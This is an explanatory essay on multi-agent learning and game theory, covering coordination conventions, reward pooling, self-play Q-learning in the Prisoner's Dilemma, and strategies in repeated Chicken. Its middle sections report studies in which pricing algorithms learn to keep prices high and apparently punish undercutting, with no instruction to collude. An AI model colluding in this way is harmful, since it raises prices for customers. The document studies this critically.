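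Other learning rules seem better suited. *How individuals learn to take turns* models two drivers choosing between two routes. A driver whose recent payoff falls below its average changes its response with some probability, and otherwise keeps it. Random switching can break the tie, and keeping what works then preserves the alternation. Results can also vary between runs of the same algorithm. In the repeated Chicken experiments of *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), some pairs of learners settled on fixed moves, while others kept mixing moves, with both players' probabilities near 0.8 or near 0.6.

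### Why a convention can fail with a new partner

Self-play can find a convention that works perfectly between copies, but another training run may not find the same one. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that must swerve to avoid each other. Each training run settles on left or right at random, so robots from different runs crash half the time. Researchers detect this problem with cross-play, which tests an agent with partners trained separately from it.

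The same thing happens in Chicken. Suppose half of all training runs learn "the first seat yields" and half learn "the second seat yields". When two agents with the same convention meet, they average 4.5. When their conventions differ, they both yield in one seating and both stand firm in the other, which averages 2. Overall they average 3.25, less than they would get by always yielding.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. They score only if they choose the same lever, and nine of the levers are worth 1 point while the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents learn to pull one of the 1-point levers together, but a separately trained partner picks the same one only a ninth of the time, for an average of 0.11 points. The 0.9 lever is a much better choice with a stranger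 because it's the only one that stands out.

The Other-Play algorithm finds this answer by training the agent with a relabelled version of itself. A relabelling renames states, observations and actions without changing the game, for example by swapping two of the 1-point levers. The programmer supplies the list of possible relabellings. In each training game, the program draws one at random for each player and translates what that player sees and does. Ordinary self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), the reward when the two players' policies play together. Other-Play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ. A habit of pulling one particular 1-point lever now succeeds only a ninth of the time in training too, so the agent drops it.

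If we apply this method to Chicken, give both copies the sum of their payoffs, and count swapping the seats as a relabelling, a rule based on seats loses its advantage. The best policy then yields with an average probability of 0.9 across the seats, which again gives 4.05.

Hu and colleagues proved that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other can't do better with a different learning rule, provided that neither has any labels to rely on. They tested Other-Play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and have to give each other hints. The maximum score is 25. They trained twelve agents with each method. The "extra task" in the table was to predict whether a card was safe to play or discard.

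| Training method | Score with its own training partner | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores with training partners are almost identical, so they can't be used to predict the failures in cross-play. In one pair of self-play agents, the first hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but the second took it to mean "play your second card". Training a population of agents, which helped AlphaStar avoid cycling through the same strategies, didn't produce high cross-play scores here. Hu and colleagues point out that this method would necessarily fail in the lever game.

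They also had 20 members of a board game club play with two of the agents. The players averaged 15.75 with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three. The trial was small, but it also shows that cross-play can be too easy a test. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) tests how well such algorithms perform when details of their implementation change.

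Other-Play didn't remove every private convention. Some agents learned to use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which still works when the colours are relabelled because it treats them all alike. Later researchers built the symmetries into the network, or trained agents to interpret moves as if the partner had chosen them at random. According to *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024), agents trained with these methods to avoid specialised conventions can't coordinate with partners that use them. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) calls coordination with unfamiliar partners a key benchmark for cooperation between humans and AI.

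### When pooled rewards make a sacrifice worthwhile

So far, yielding has paid only when the other player stood firm. A programmer can make larger sacrifices worthwhile by giving each agent a share of the others' rewards. Suppose each of n agents receives (1 − t) times its own reward plus t times the group average. One agent can pay a cost c to give the others a total benefit b. Its own reward falls by c and the average rises by (b − c)/n, so the amount it receives changes by

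−(1 − t)c + t(b − c)/n.

This is positive when b − c > n·c·(1 − t)/t. The left side is the group's net gain, and the right side is the amount that gain must exceed for the agent to benefit.

The condition for pooled rewards has the same form as Hamilton's rule in biology. In 1964 W. D. Hamilton argued that natural selection favours helping a relative when r·b > c, where r is how closely related the two are. For pooled rewards, r is replaced by t/(n(1 − t) + t). The table shows the smallest benefit that justifies a cost of 1 in a group of five.

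| Share pooled, t | Benefit to others must exceed | Equivalent relatedness, r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12.67 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 6.00 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 2.25 | 0.44 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An agent in this group would treat the others like full siblings (r = 0.5) at t = 0.83. Larger groups need more pooling, because each agent gets a smaller share of the benefit. With 50 agents and t = 0.8, the benefit has to exceed 13.5 rather than 2.25.

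The analogy with genetic relatedness (r) does not hold for copies trained by ordinary self-play. Hamilton's rule favours helping between genetically identical animals whenever the benefit exceeds the cost, because their r is 1. Two agents with identical weights have an r of 0, since each is trained on its own reward.

OpenAI used this formula in OpenAI Five, a system that played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes fight each other. It called t "team spirit". OpenAI (2018) described raising it from 0 to 1 during training. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the system that beat the world champions started at 0.3 and finished at 1. The developers wanted full pooling eventually but started low because an agent that receives a fifth of everyone's rewards can't easily tell which of them it earned. In a second training run, Rerun, team spirit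 had reached only 0.8 when the agents matched the original system's skill.

In the game's reward table, a hero lost 1 point for dying and earned 0.006 for each unit of gold. If we ignore a death's other effects, dying to win gold for teammates was worthwhile at t = 0.3 only if they gained more than about 2,110 gold. The threshold fell to 375 at t = 0.8 and 167 at t = 1.

OpenAI reported that the team repeatedly gave up its safest part of the map in exchange for control of the enemy's. Blitz, a professional commentator who played against it, said it felt like "five selfless players". But the trade was a strategy for the whole team, so it doesn't show one hero sacrificing for another. The heroes also had an easy way to divide up the work, because in the final system they were controlled by five replicas of one network, and each replica's input included which hero it was playing.

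### Why full pooling still leaves a tie

If both players in Chicken receive the sum of their rewards, each gets the same reward whichever one yields, but they still have to make different moves.

| | Other yields | Other stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 8, 8 | 9, 9 |
| Stand firm | 9, 9 | 0, 0 |

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, study games like this one, in which all players receive the same payoff. They consider the case where players in interchangeable positions use the same strategy. Their main theorem is that if no small change these players make together improves the payoff, no player can improve it by changing strategy alone, however large the change.

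The proof is by contradiction. It supposes that one player could raise the payoff by switching to some action, then has every interchangeable player shift a tiny probability ε towards that action. The chance that exactly one player's move changes is roughly proportional to ε, while the chance that two or more change is proportional to ε² or less. If ε is small enough, the gain from single changes outweighs any harm from simultaneous ones, so the payoff rises. This contradicts the assumption that no small shared change could improve the strategy.

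We can check this on the probability of 0.9. If the players yield with probabilities x and y, each receives

S(x, y) = 9x + 9y − 10xy.

When x = y = p, this is 18p − 10p², which reaches its maximum of 8.1 at p = 0.9. Against a partner that yields with probability 0.9, yielding earns 8 × 0.9 + 9 × 0.1 = 8.1 and standing firm earns 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, so neither player can gain by changing alone, as the theorem requires. When each player received only its own reward, standing firm earned 6.3 against such a partner and yielding earned 3.8, so 0.9 is an equilibrium only because the rewards are pooled.

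The players can still do better if they change in opposite directions. If one yields with probability 1 and the other with probability 0.8, each receives 8.2, and if one always yields and the other never does, each receives 9. Emmons and colleagues prove that, outside a class of special cases, small, different changes to different players can improve the best shared strategy exactly when that strategy involves randomising. To improve on a shared policy trained to 0.9, an engineer therefore has to change both copies in different ways, because retraining one while the other stays fixed gains nothing.

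To see how often randomising helps, they generated random games with two to five players and two to five actions. The best shared strategy they found involved randomising in 36% to 60% of cases, depending on the size of the game. It never did in games designed to reward players most when everyone chooses the same action.

Copies sometimes do best by choosing an outcome that doesn't require them to take different roles. In another of their examples, ten robots each receive 1 if they all choose action a, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c. Any other combination earns nothing. If identical robots aim for the second outcome, their best chance is for each to choose b with probability 0.1 and c otherwise. This succeeds only about 39% of the time, so they are better off all choosing a.

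## How learning against oneself can turn defection into cooperation

Copies can also learn to cooperate without pooling their rewards. In *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues prove this for Q-learning. Economists worry about similar behaviour in programs that set prices.

### Q-learning with one table for both seats

A Q-learner stores its estimates of long-run reward in a table, with one entry, Q(s, a), for each action a in each situation s. After each round it updates the entry it has just used:

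new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward the learner received, s′ is the situation it is in now, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracket is the difference between what the round turned out to be worth and what the learner expected. The step size α sets the fraction of this difference that is added to the estimate, such as a tenth when α = 0.1.

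In the proof, the situation is the pair of moves from the previous round, with the player's own move written first, so CD means the player cooperated and the other defected. Both copies choose their moves from the same table, which has eight entries, one for each of the two actions in each of the four situations. A copy usually takes the action with the higher estimate, called the greedy action, and takes the other with a small probability ε to explore.

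The payoffs depend on a number g between 1 and 2 that sets how rewarding cooperation is. Each player gets 2g if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one player defects, it gets 2 + g and the other gets g. Most of the experiments use g = 1.8 and a discount factor of 0.6.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3.6, 3.6 | 1.8, 3.8 |
| Defect | 3.8, 1.8 | 2, 2 |

Cooperating together forever is then worth 3.6/(1 − 0.6) = 9 to each player, and defecting together forever is worth 5.

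### Which strategies are best responses to themselves

A deterministic strategy that remembers one round specifies a move for each of the four situations, so there are 16 such strategies. In *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Usui and Ueda (2021) checked which of them are best responses to themselves from every situation. Two learners who take turns finding their best response to each other can settle on a shared strategy only if it passes this test. Three strategies pass, not counting any that pass only at a single value of the discount factor. The table shows these three and two that fail.

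| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Best response to itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | Yes |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D | If γ > 0.11 |
| Pavlov | C | D | D | C | If γ > 0.125 |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D | No |
| Lose-shift | D | D | D | C | No |

Tit-for-tat fails because it defects after CD (the player cooperated and the opponent defected) but cooperates after CC (both cooperated). An opponent that plays tit-for-tat copies the player's last move, which was to cooperate in both cases, so it will cooperate next in both. The player therefore faces the same future, and whichever move is better after CC must also be better after CD.

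To find the condition for Pavlov, suppose both copies have been cooperating and one considers defecting. It earns 3.8 instead of 3.6 in that round. Since the moves didn't match, both copies defect in the next round and earn 2 instead of 3.6. Their moves match again, so they go back to cooperating. Defecting gains 0.2 now and loses 1.6 one round later, so it doesn't pay if 1.6γ > 0.2, or γ > 0.125. In general, the discount factor must exceed

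(temptation − mutual cooperation) / (mutual cooperation − mutual defection),

where the temptation is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. The same comparison applies after mutual defection, when a Pavlov opponent is about to cooperate. After a mismatch the opponent is about to defect, so the player does best to defect too. Bertrand and colleagues give this condition, but later in the paper print a version with (temptation − mutual defection) on top. This must be a mistake, because that ratio exceeds 1 in every Prisoner's Dilemma, and a discount factor can't.

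Whether Pavlov is stable depends on the payoffs. In the more familiar Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who defects against Pavlov gains 2 and then loses 2 in the next round. Any discounting makes the loss smaller than the gain, so Pavlov is never stable. Grim trigger is stable if the discount factor is above 0.5, because its punishment doesn't end.

### From always defecting to Pavlov

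Bertrand and colleagues start both copies with a table that favours defecting in every situation. They first consider copies that never explore. Because these copies read the same table and start from the same situation, they always make the same move, so they only ever see mutual cooperation, which earns each copy 3.6, and mutual defection, which earns each 2. Neither ever earns the 3.8 for defecting while the other cooperates. Each copy still learns only from its own reward, but the rewards it compares are 3.6 and 2, as if it chose the move for both.

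Suppose the estimates after DD are 7 for defecting and 6 for cooperating, the estimates after CC are 8.5 and 8, and α is 0.1.

| Rounds | Moves | Estimate that drives the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1–17 | Both defect | Defecting after DD falls from 7 to just under 6 |
| 18–21 | Both cooperate, then both defect, twice | Defecting after CC falls from 8.5 to 7.99 |
| 22 onwards | Both cooperate | Cooperating after CC rises from 8 towards 9 |

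During the first 17 rounds, the estimate for defecting after DD falls towards 5, the true value of permanent mutual defection. Once it drops below 6, cooperating looks better, and both copies switch in the same round. If only one had switched, it would have earned 1.8 and had a reason to switch back.

The copies still prefer to defect after mutual cooperation (CC), so they now alternate between CC and mutual defection (DD), which is the lose-shift strategy. Each time they defect after CC, they earn 2 and their estimate for defecting there falls. If they alternated forever, this estimate would settle at (2 + 0.6 × 3.6)/(1 − 0.6²) = 6.5. After two of these defections, it is below 8, the estimate for cooperating. From then on the copies cooperate after both CC and DD, which is the Pavlov strategy, and their later experience doesn't change this policy.

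We can now see why the proof needs particular starting estimates:

- The estimate for cooperating after DD must start between 5 and 6.5. If it is below 5, defecting never looks worse, and the copies defect forever.
- The estimate for cooperating after CC must start between 6.5 and 9, and above the estimate for defecting after DD. If it is below 6.5, the copies can alternate forever. If it is above 9, it falls while they cooperate, and they may return to defecting.

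Researchers call such starting values optimistic because they overstate what the learner can get from defecting. The learner tries another action only after experience lowers its estimate for defecting.

Pavlov also requires the copies to defect after a mismatch, but without exploration they never experience one. The table entries for mismatches therefore keep their starting values, which happened to favour defecting. So the threat that makes cooperation stable is left over from the original policy rather than learned.

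### What happens when the copies explore

With exploration, the copies sometimes make different moves. Bertrand and colleagues prove that the copies still reach a cooperative policy with high probability if ε and α are small enough. The number of rounds this takes is proportional to 1/α. The theorem counts lose-shift as cooperative, even though players who alternate average only 2.8 per round.

To test it, they ran 100 simulations of 2,000 rounds for each combination of ε and α. Cooperation was more common when both were small, and no run produced cooperation with ε = 0.2. The paper's explanation is that Pavlov is no longer stable with that much exploration. But according to the equations in its appendix, Pavlov stays stable with these payoffs until ε reaches about 0.26, so the copies may never have reached Pavlov.

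The paper also replaces the table with a neural network, a method called deep Q-learning. A programmer can't set a network's estimates directly, so the researchers first trained it against an opponent that moved at random. In a table, completely random play leads to estimates of 7.25 for defecting and 7.05 for cooperating in every situation. The estimate for cooperating breaks one of the conditions because it is above 6.5, but with α = 0.1 and no exploration the updates still lead to Pavlov in nine rounds.

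After this preparation, the network played against itself while ε fell from 0.5 to 0.01. In the runs shown, it went from always defecting to playing Pavlov after about 6,000 updates. On the way, it started cooperating after CD and later went back to defecting there, so here the copies do seem to have learned the punishment from experience.

### Two learners with separate tables

Bertrand and colleagues call exact self-play the major limitation of their analysis. If each learner has its own table, one can start cooperating while the other is still defecting, and the first will then learn that cooperation brings low rewards.

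In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) studied two such learners that used a close relative of Q-learning and started from random estimates. They first removed the randomness from learning by applying the exact average change to each estimate instead of updating it from individual rounds. At best, 40–50% of starting points then led to Pavlov, and only if the step size and exploration rate were both below about 0.1. When the learners jumped straight to a best response at each update, at most 1.6% of starting strategies led to Pavlov.

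When Barfuss and Meylahn put the randomness back by letting the learners update from batches of a few thousand actual rounds, more than 80% of runs ended in Pavlov. They suggest that random fluctuations push learners out of the other two equilibria more easily than out of Pavlov. This is plausible because Pavlov recovers from mistakes. If one player defects by accident, both defect in the next round and then cooperate again. Under grim trigger, the same accident leads to defection that lasts until both players happen to cooperate in the same round.

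Copies can learn to cooperate without sharing a table, but they may need many rounds. The batch learners took on the order of 100,000 rounds, and learners that updated after every round took about a million. Both used discount factors of 0.98 or more, much higher than the 0.6 in the proof.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Price competition can be a Prisoner's Dilemma too. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated firms that repeatedly set prices for competing products. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) replicated the study and listed its demand formula, from which we can calculate each firm's profit per period. With two firms, the competitive price, at which neither gains by changing its price alone, is about 1.47. The monopoly price, which a single owner of both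 firms would choose, is about 1.93. Profits in the table are in hundredths.

| | Other charges 1.93 | Other charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge 1.93 | 34, 34 | 12, 37 |
| Charge 1.47 | 37, 12 | 22, 22 |

The two firms used copies of the same Q-learning algorithm, but each copy had its own table. In every period, both copies chose one of 15 prices at the same time, knowing only the two prices from the previous period. Each table therefore had 3,375 entries, one for each of the 15 prices in each of the 225 (15 × 15) possible situations. The programs had a discount factor of 0.95 and explored less over time. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each set of parameters and continued each session until the programs' behaviour settled, which typically took hundreds of thousands of periods.

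In the main experiment, the programs' profits were 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, or about 32 in the units above. The programs had no way to communicate, and nobody had told them to collude. Prices fell as the number of firms grew, but were still well above the competitive level with three or four firms. The effect also persisted when the firms' costs or demand differed.

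High prices alone don't prove collusion, which for economists requires a scheme of rewards and punishments that makes undercutting unprofitable. Calvano and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which programs with no memory, which couldn't punish each other, kept prices even higher than programs with memory. The programs without memory had probably failed to find the best strategy.

After the programs had settled, Calvano and colleagues tested for punishment by forcing one of them to undercut the other for a single period. The other program cut its price as well, and over the next few periods both returned to the original high prices. The first program lost more from the undercut than it gained. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting.

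### Whether this is real collusion

Later researchers distinguish genuine collusion, in which punishment keeps prices high, from the spurious kind, in which the programs haven't discovered that undercutting is profitable. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning firms can lock in high prices, but classes this result as spurious because the firms never learn the value of undercutting. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) repeats the forced price cut and suggests that the programs may simply return to their usual prices after any shock.

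Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this far more thoroughly. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs, switched learning off, and ran several experiments on the same pairs. The price index in the table is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

| Experiment | Result |
|---|---|
| Force one program to undercut for one period | The other cuts its price in 1,013 of 1,024 pairs |
| Force one program to raise its price instead | The other cuts its price in 960 of 1,024 pairs |
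| Play against a rival that cooperates until undercut, then never again | 77% of programs undercut it within four periods |
| Calculate the best possible reply to the trained partner | Profit rises by 17.5% on average |
| Swap in a partner from another training run | Price index falls from 0.67 to 0.13 |

This result doesn't rule out collusion, even though it looks odd for a program to punish its rival for raising prices. Pavlov does the same, because it defects after any mismatch, whoever caused it. In the same study, 89% of pairs always returned to the same price pattern from any of the 225 starting situations. Two Pavlov players would also do this, returning to mutual cooperation within two rounds from any starting point.

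The other experiments cast more doubt on the claim that the programs had learned to punish. When Pavlov is stable, no plan earns more against it than cooperating, whereas almost all the pricing programs could have earned more by exploiting their partner. A Pavlov player also wouldn't undercut a rival that was cooperating with it. The single-period undercut that Calvano and colleagues tested was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. The profitable plans departed from the usual prices for longer and took the partner's reactions into account, but the programs never tried them.

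Training may explain part of this gap. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained most of their pairs for a fixed two million steps. When they retrained five pairs with the original study's stopping rule, the gain from the best reply fell to 10.4%. Five pairs are too few to show how much further the gain might fall.

The likely cause is that exploration fades before the programs have tried most of the table. Entries for unusual prices keep their starting values or reflect only a few trials, much like the entries for mismatched moves in the proof by Bertrand and colleagues. With more prices, the same amount of training has to cover more situations. The price index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.23 with 200.

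The failure with new partners resembles what happens in Chicken and Hanabi, where copies develop private conventions. Calvano and colleagues had seen the same failure when they swapped partners but let the programs keep learning. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that Eschenbaum and colleagues found collusion survived a change of partner if each program could see only its own last price. A program with less information has less opportunity to adapt to one partner's quirks.

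### Whether collusion depends on slow or identical learners

A Q-learner updates only the table entry for the price it charged. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that programs that maximize only immediate profit arrive at competitive prices if they also update the entries for prices they didn't charge, using the profit those prices would have earned. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites their work as evidence that collusion comes from the way Q-learning updates its table. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, reports that Q-learning programs also don't collude if they explore enough.

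Synchronized learning may also help the programs keep prices high. Banchio and Mantegazza describe how two learners without memory can do this because their estimation errors are correlated. Each program's profit depends on both prices, so their estimates tend to rise and fall together, though less closely than when two copies read the same table. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) tests firms that don't always change their prices at the same time, and concludes that adding randomness to the timing of updates can reduce collusion.

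Slowness seems to be specific to Q-learning. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) studies more advanced algorithms in the same simulated market. In some runs, they learned to collude much faster than the programs of Calvano and colleagues. In those runs, each algorithm also ended with a best response to the other, a test that most of the pairs in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* failed.

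A firm might also train its program in advance. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025) reports an experiment in which people could hand their pricing to a Q-learning program, trained beforehand because Q-learning is too slow to learn in a live market. The program punishes undercutting and then forgives. The paper notes that a firm could write such a rule directly, so copies could collude even if they couldn't learn to do so themselves.

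Learned coordination doesn't always harm customers. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), sellers' programs set both prices and advertising bids. For some parameter values, the programs learned prices below the competitive level, presumably because sellers who avoid bidding against each other have lower costs.

### Evidence from German petrol stations

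The best-known evidence from a real market comes from Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), who studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widespread after 2017. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a study of language models that set prices, recounts their finding that in places with two competing stations, profit margins rose after both adopted the software but not when only one did. We would expect this if the programs had learned to cooperate with each other. If the software had only predicted demand better, a single adopter should have benefited too.

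The margins rose gradually over about two years, which would also fit programs that needed time to learn. But *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* notes that human sellers have taken about as long to start colluding, so the delay doesn't show that the software was responsible.

It's also unclear whether the stations used programs like the simulated ones. Firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) finds no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing. The petrol data therefore support the concern that pricing programs can raise prices together, but they can't show whether the programs punish undercutting or have just never learned that it is profitable.

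## Bullying, yielding and reciprocating in a repeated game

Programmers can write punishment into an agent's strategy instead of waiting for the agent to learn it. They can also write a strategy that always insists on the larger share, or one that always gives way. Each strategy's payoff depends on the opponent's strategy, so choosing among them is itself a game.

### Bully and Godfather

In *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, Littman and Stone (2001) describe two strategies for playing against an opponent that learns. They had in mind radio spectrum auctions, where bidders cannot legally talk to each other but can make threats through their bids. Stone and Littman's *Leading Best-Response Strategies in Repeated Games* gives an example in which two bidders compete for licence 63, and one of them is already winning licence 37 for $1 million. The other bids $1.1 million for licence 37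 and $13,000,037 for licence 63. It presumably chose the last two digits to show its rival which licence the rival will lose if it keeps competing for licence 63.

Their first strategy, Bully, finds the opponent's best reply to each of its own moves, then always plays the move that gives Bully the highest payoff after that reply. In Chicken with the payoffs used earlier (4 each if both yield, 2 for the one who yields and 7 for the other if only one does, 0 each for a crash), Bully gets 2 if it yields, because the opponent's best reply is to stand firm, and 7 if it stands firm, because the best reply is to yield, so it always stands firm.

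Godfather picks a pair of moves that gives both players more than their security levels, the payoffs they can guarantee themselves whatever the other does. In Chicken, a player can guarantee itself 2 by always yielding, and both players get more than that if both yield, so Godfather can choose that pair. It starts by playing its half of the pair. Whenever the opponent doesn't play the other half, Godfather spends the next round limiting the opponent to its security level. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this strategy is tit-for-tat.

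Littman and Stone tested both strategies against Q-learners in games where each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. In their version of Chicken, "cooperate" means yield, and if only one player yields, it gets 1.5 and the other gets 3.5. In the assurance game, a player does best by matching the other's move. The table shows what three kinds of player earned against a Q-learner that remembers its own last move.

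| Game | Another such learner | Bully | Godfather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.20 | 1.20 | 2.95 |
| Assurance | 1.66 | 2.85 | 2.81 |
| Chicken | 2.87 | 3.37 | 2.95 |

Bully does best in Chicken because a learning opponent discovers that yielding is better than crashing. It fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the best reply to defection is to defect. Godfather needs an opponent that can connect a punishment with its own move in the previous round. Against a learner with no memory, Godfather averaged only 1.38 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

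Littman and Stone didn't run either strategy against a copy of itself, but they point out that in Chicken two Godfathers would cooperate and two Bullies would crash every round. Bully assumes that its opponent will adapt, and a copy of Bully never does. They describe the result as a "meta-game of chicken", in which each player puts off learning as long as possible, hoping the other will learn first. An agent can even gain by appearing too stupid to understand threats, since nobody has a reason to threaten it.

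### What threats can support

Godfather's threats are based on the folk theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that if a game goes on indefinitely and the players are patient enough, any average payoffs the game can produce can arise in a Nash equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than its security level.

Suppose two players agree to yield every round in Chicken, and if one of them ever stands firm, the other will stand firm for good. A player who breaks the agreement earns 7 once and at most 2 in every later round. With a discount factor of γ, this averages

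7(1 − γ) + 2γ = 7 − 5γ,

which is no better than 4 if γ is at least 0.6.

Godfather forgives more quickly, and with these payoffs its threat is too weak. An opponent that stands firm in one round and yields in the next earns 7 and then 2, an average of 4.5 instead of 4. But Godfather earns 2 and then 7, so an opponent that tries to exploit it ends up taking turns with it. The problem doesn't arise in Littman and Stone's version of Chicken, where each player averages 2.5 from taking turns and gets 3 from mutual yielding. Stone and Littman extend the idea to games in which no single pair of moves is good enough. The players then use threats to enforce a fixed sequence of two pairs, which in a symmetric game means simple alternation.

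The folk theorem doesn't predict which equilibrium the players will reach. Two patient players in Chicken could also settle on one standing firm in four of every five rounds and the other in the fifth, for average payoffs of 6 and 3. The theorem also requires an open-ended game. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* explains that if both players know which round of a Prisoner's Dilemma is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first round.

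### Three strategies in repeated Chicken

The table compares three strategies in a long game of Chicken. A bully (B) always stands firm. A yielder (Y) always yields. A reciprocator (R) yields until the other player stands firm, and stands firm from then on. Each entry is the long-run average payoff to the player named on the left.

| | Against B | Against Y | Against R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bully (B) | 0 | 7 | 0 |
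| Yielder (Y) | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Reciprocator (R) | 0 | 4 | 4 |

A bully and a yielder are in equilibrium. The bully would earn 4 instead of 7 by switching to either other strategy, and the yielder would earn 0 instead of 2. Two reciprocators are also in equilibrium, since neither can earn more than 4 against the other. Two yielders also earn 4 each, but they are not in equilibrium because either could earn 7 by switching to bullying.

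If two copies have to use the same strategy, they can only reach the outcomes on the diagonal, where each gets 0 for bullying, 4 for yielding or 4 for reciprocating. They can't reach the equilibrium in which one bullies and gets 7 while the other yields and gets 2. A programmer who expects the agent to meet only copies of itself should therefore avoid bullying, and has no reason to prefer reciprocating to yielding. Reciprocating is better than yielding only if somebody else might deploy a bully.

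The reciprocator loses nothing by threatening if the threat deters the opponent. It even gains if the opponent tests the threat once and then gives in, because the reciprocator keeps standing firm and earns 7 a round. But a committed bully never gives in, so the reciprocator earns 0 a round against it, 2 less than it would get by yielding.

A player can lose less by punishing only as much as necessary. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, look for behaviour that punishes the other player enough while giving the punisher the highest score it can get. In Chicken, the punisher could stand firm in three rounds out of seven, chosen at random, and yield in the rest. A bully then averages 7 × 4/7 = 4, no more than it would have earned by cooperating from the start. The punisher averages 2 × 4/7 = 1.14, so it loses 0.86 a round by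 punishing, instead of the 2 it would lose by standing firm every round.

Economists also have a formal argument for commitment, a theorem described in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024). A patient player that always makes the same demand of short-lived opponents earns about as much as a successful Bully, because the opponents come to expect the demand and give in. The theorem doesn't cover a meeting between two copies, because both are equally patient and have the same reason to hold out.

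### When bullies spread

Now suppose that many agents play each other at random, and that strategies with higher payoffs become more common. Let b, y and r be the shares of bullies, yielders and reciprocators. Their average payoffs are

- bullies: 7y
- yielders: 2b + 4(y + r)
- reciprocators: 4(y + r).

When bullies are rare, yielders and reciprocators both earn about 4. Bullies therefore spread if 7y > 4, that is, if more than 4/7 of the population (about 57%) yields unconditionally.

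| Bullies, yielders, reciprocators | Bully earns | Yielder earns | Reciprocator earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 30%, 69% | 2.10 | 3.98 | 3.96 |
| 1%, 50%, 49% | 3.50 | 3.98 | 3.96 |
| 1%, 60%, 39% | 4.20 | 3.98 | 3.96 |
| 60%, 40%, 0% | 2.80 | 2.80 | 1.60 |

Yielders always earn 2b more than reciprocators, because they benefit from the threat that keeps bullies rare without taking the losses of carrying it out. When there are no bullies, the two earn the same, and their shares can drift. Yielders can then slowly replace reciprocators until bullies can invade. After that, the reciprocators die out, and the population settles at 60% bullies and 40% yielders. Everyone now earns 2.8 instead of 4, and a few new reciprocators would earn only 1.6, so they can't bring cooperation back.

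Bullies need a smaller share of yielders to spread when games are shorter, because a bully earns 7 in its first round against a reciprocator, and that round makes up more of a shorter game. If a game has a 10% chance of stopping after each round, bullies spread once 52% of the population yields.

Frequent meetings between copies make it harder for bullies to spread. Suppose each agent meets a copy of itself with probability a, and a random member of the population otherwise. A rare bully earns nothing against its copy, so its average is 7y(1 − a). If a is 3/7 or more, that average never exceeds 4, and bullies can't invade even if everyone else yields.

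### Extortion and generosity

A player can also demand a larger share without insisting on everything. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, William Press and Freeman Dyson (2012) showed that a player in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can fix a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the opponent does. They call such strategies "zero-determinant" after a step in their proof. The player needs to remember only the last round, and an opponent with a longer memory still can't change the relation.

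*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a simpler proof. In a long game, a player switches from cooperating to defecting about as often as it switches back, so the changes in its probability of cooperating average to zero. If the player makes every change proportional to some combination of the two payoffs, that combination must also average to zero.

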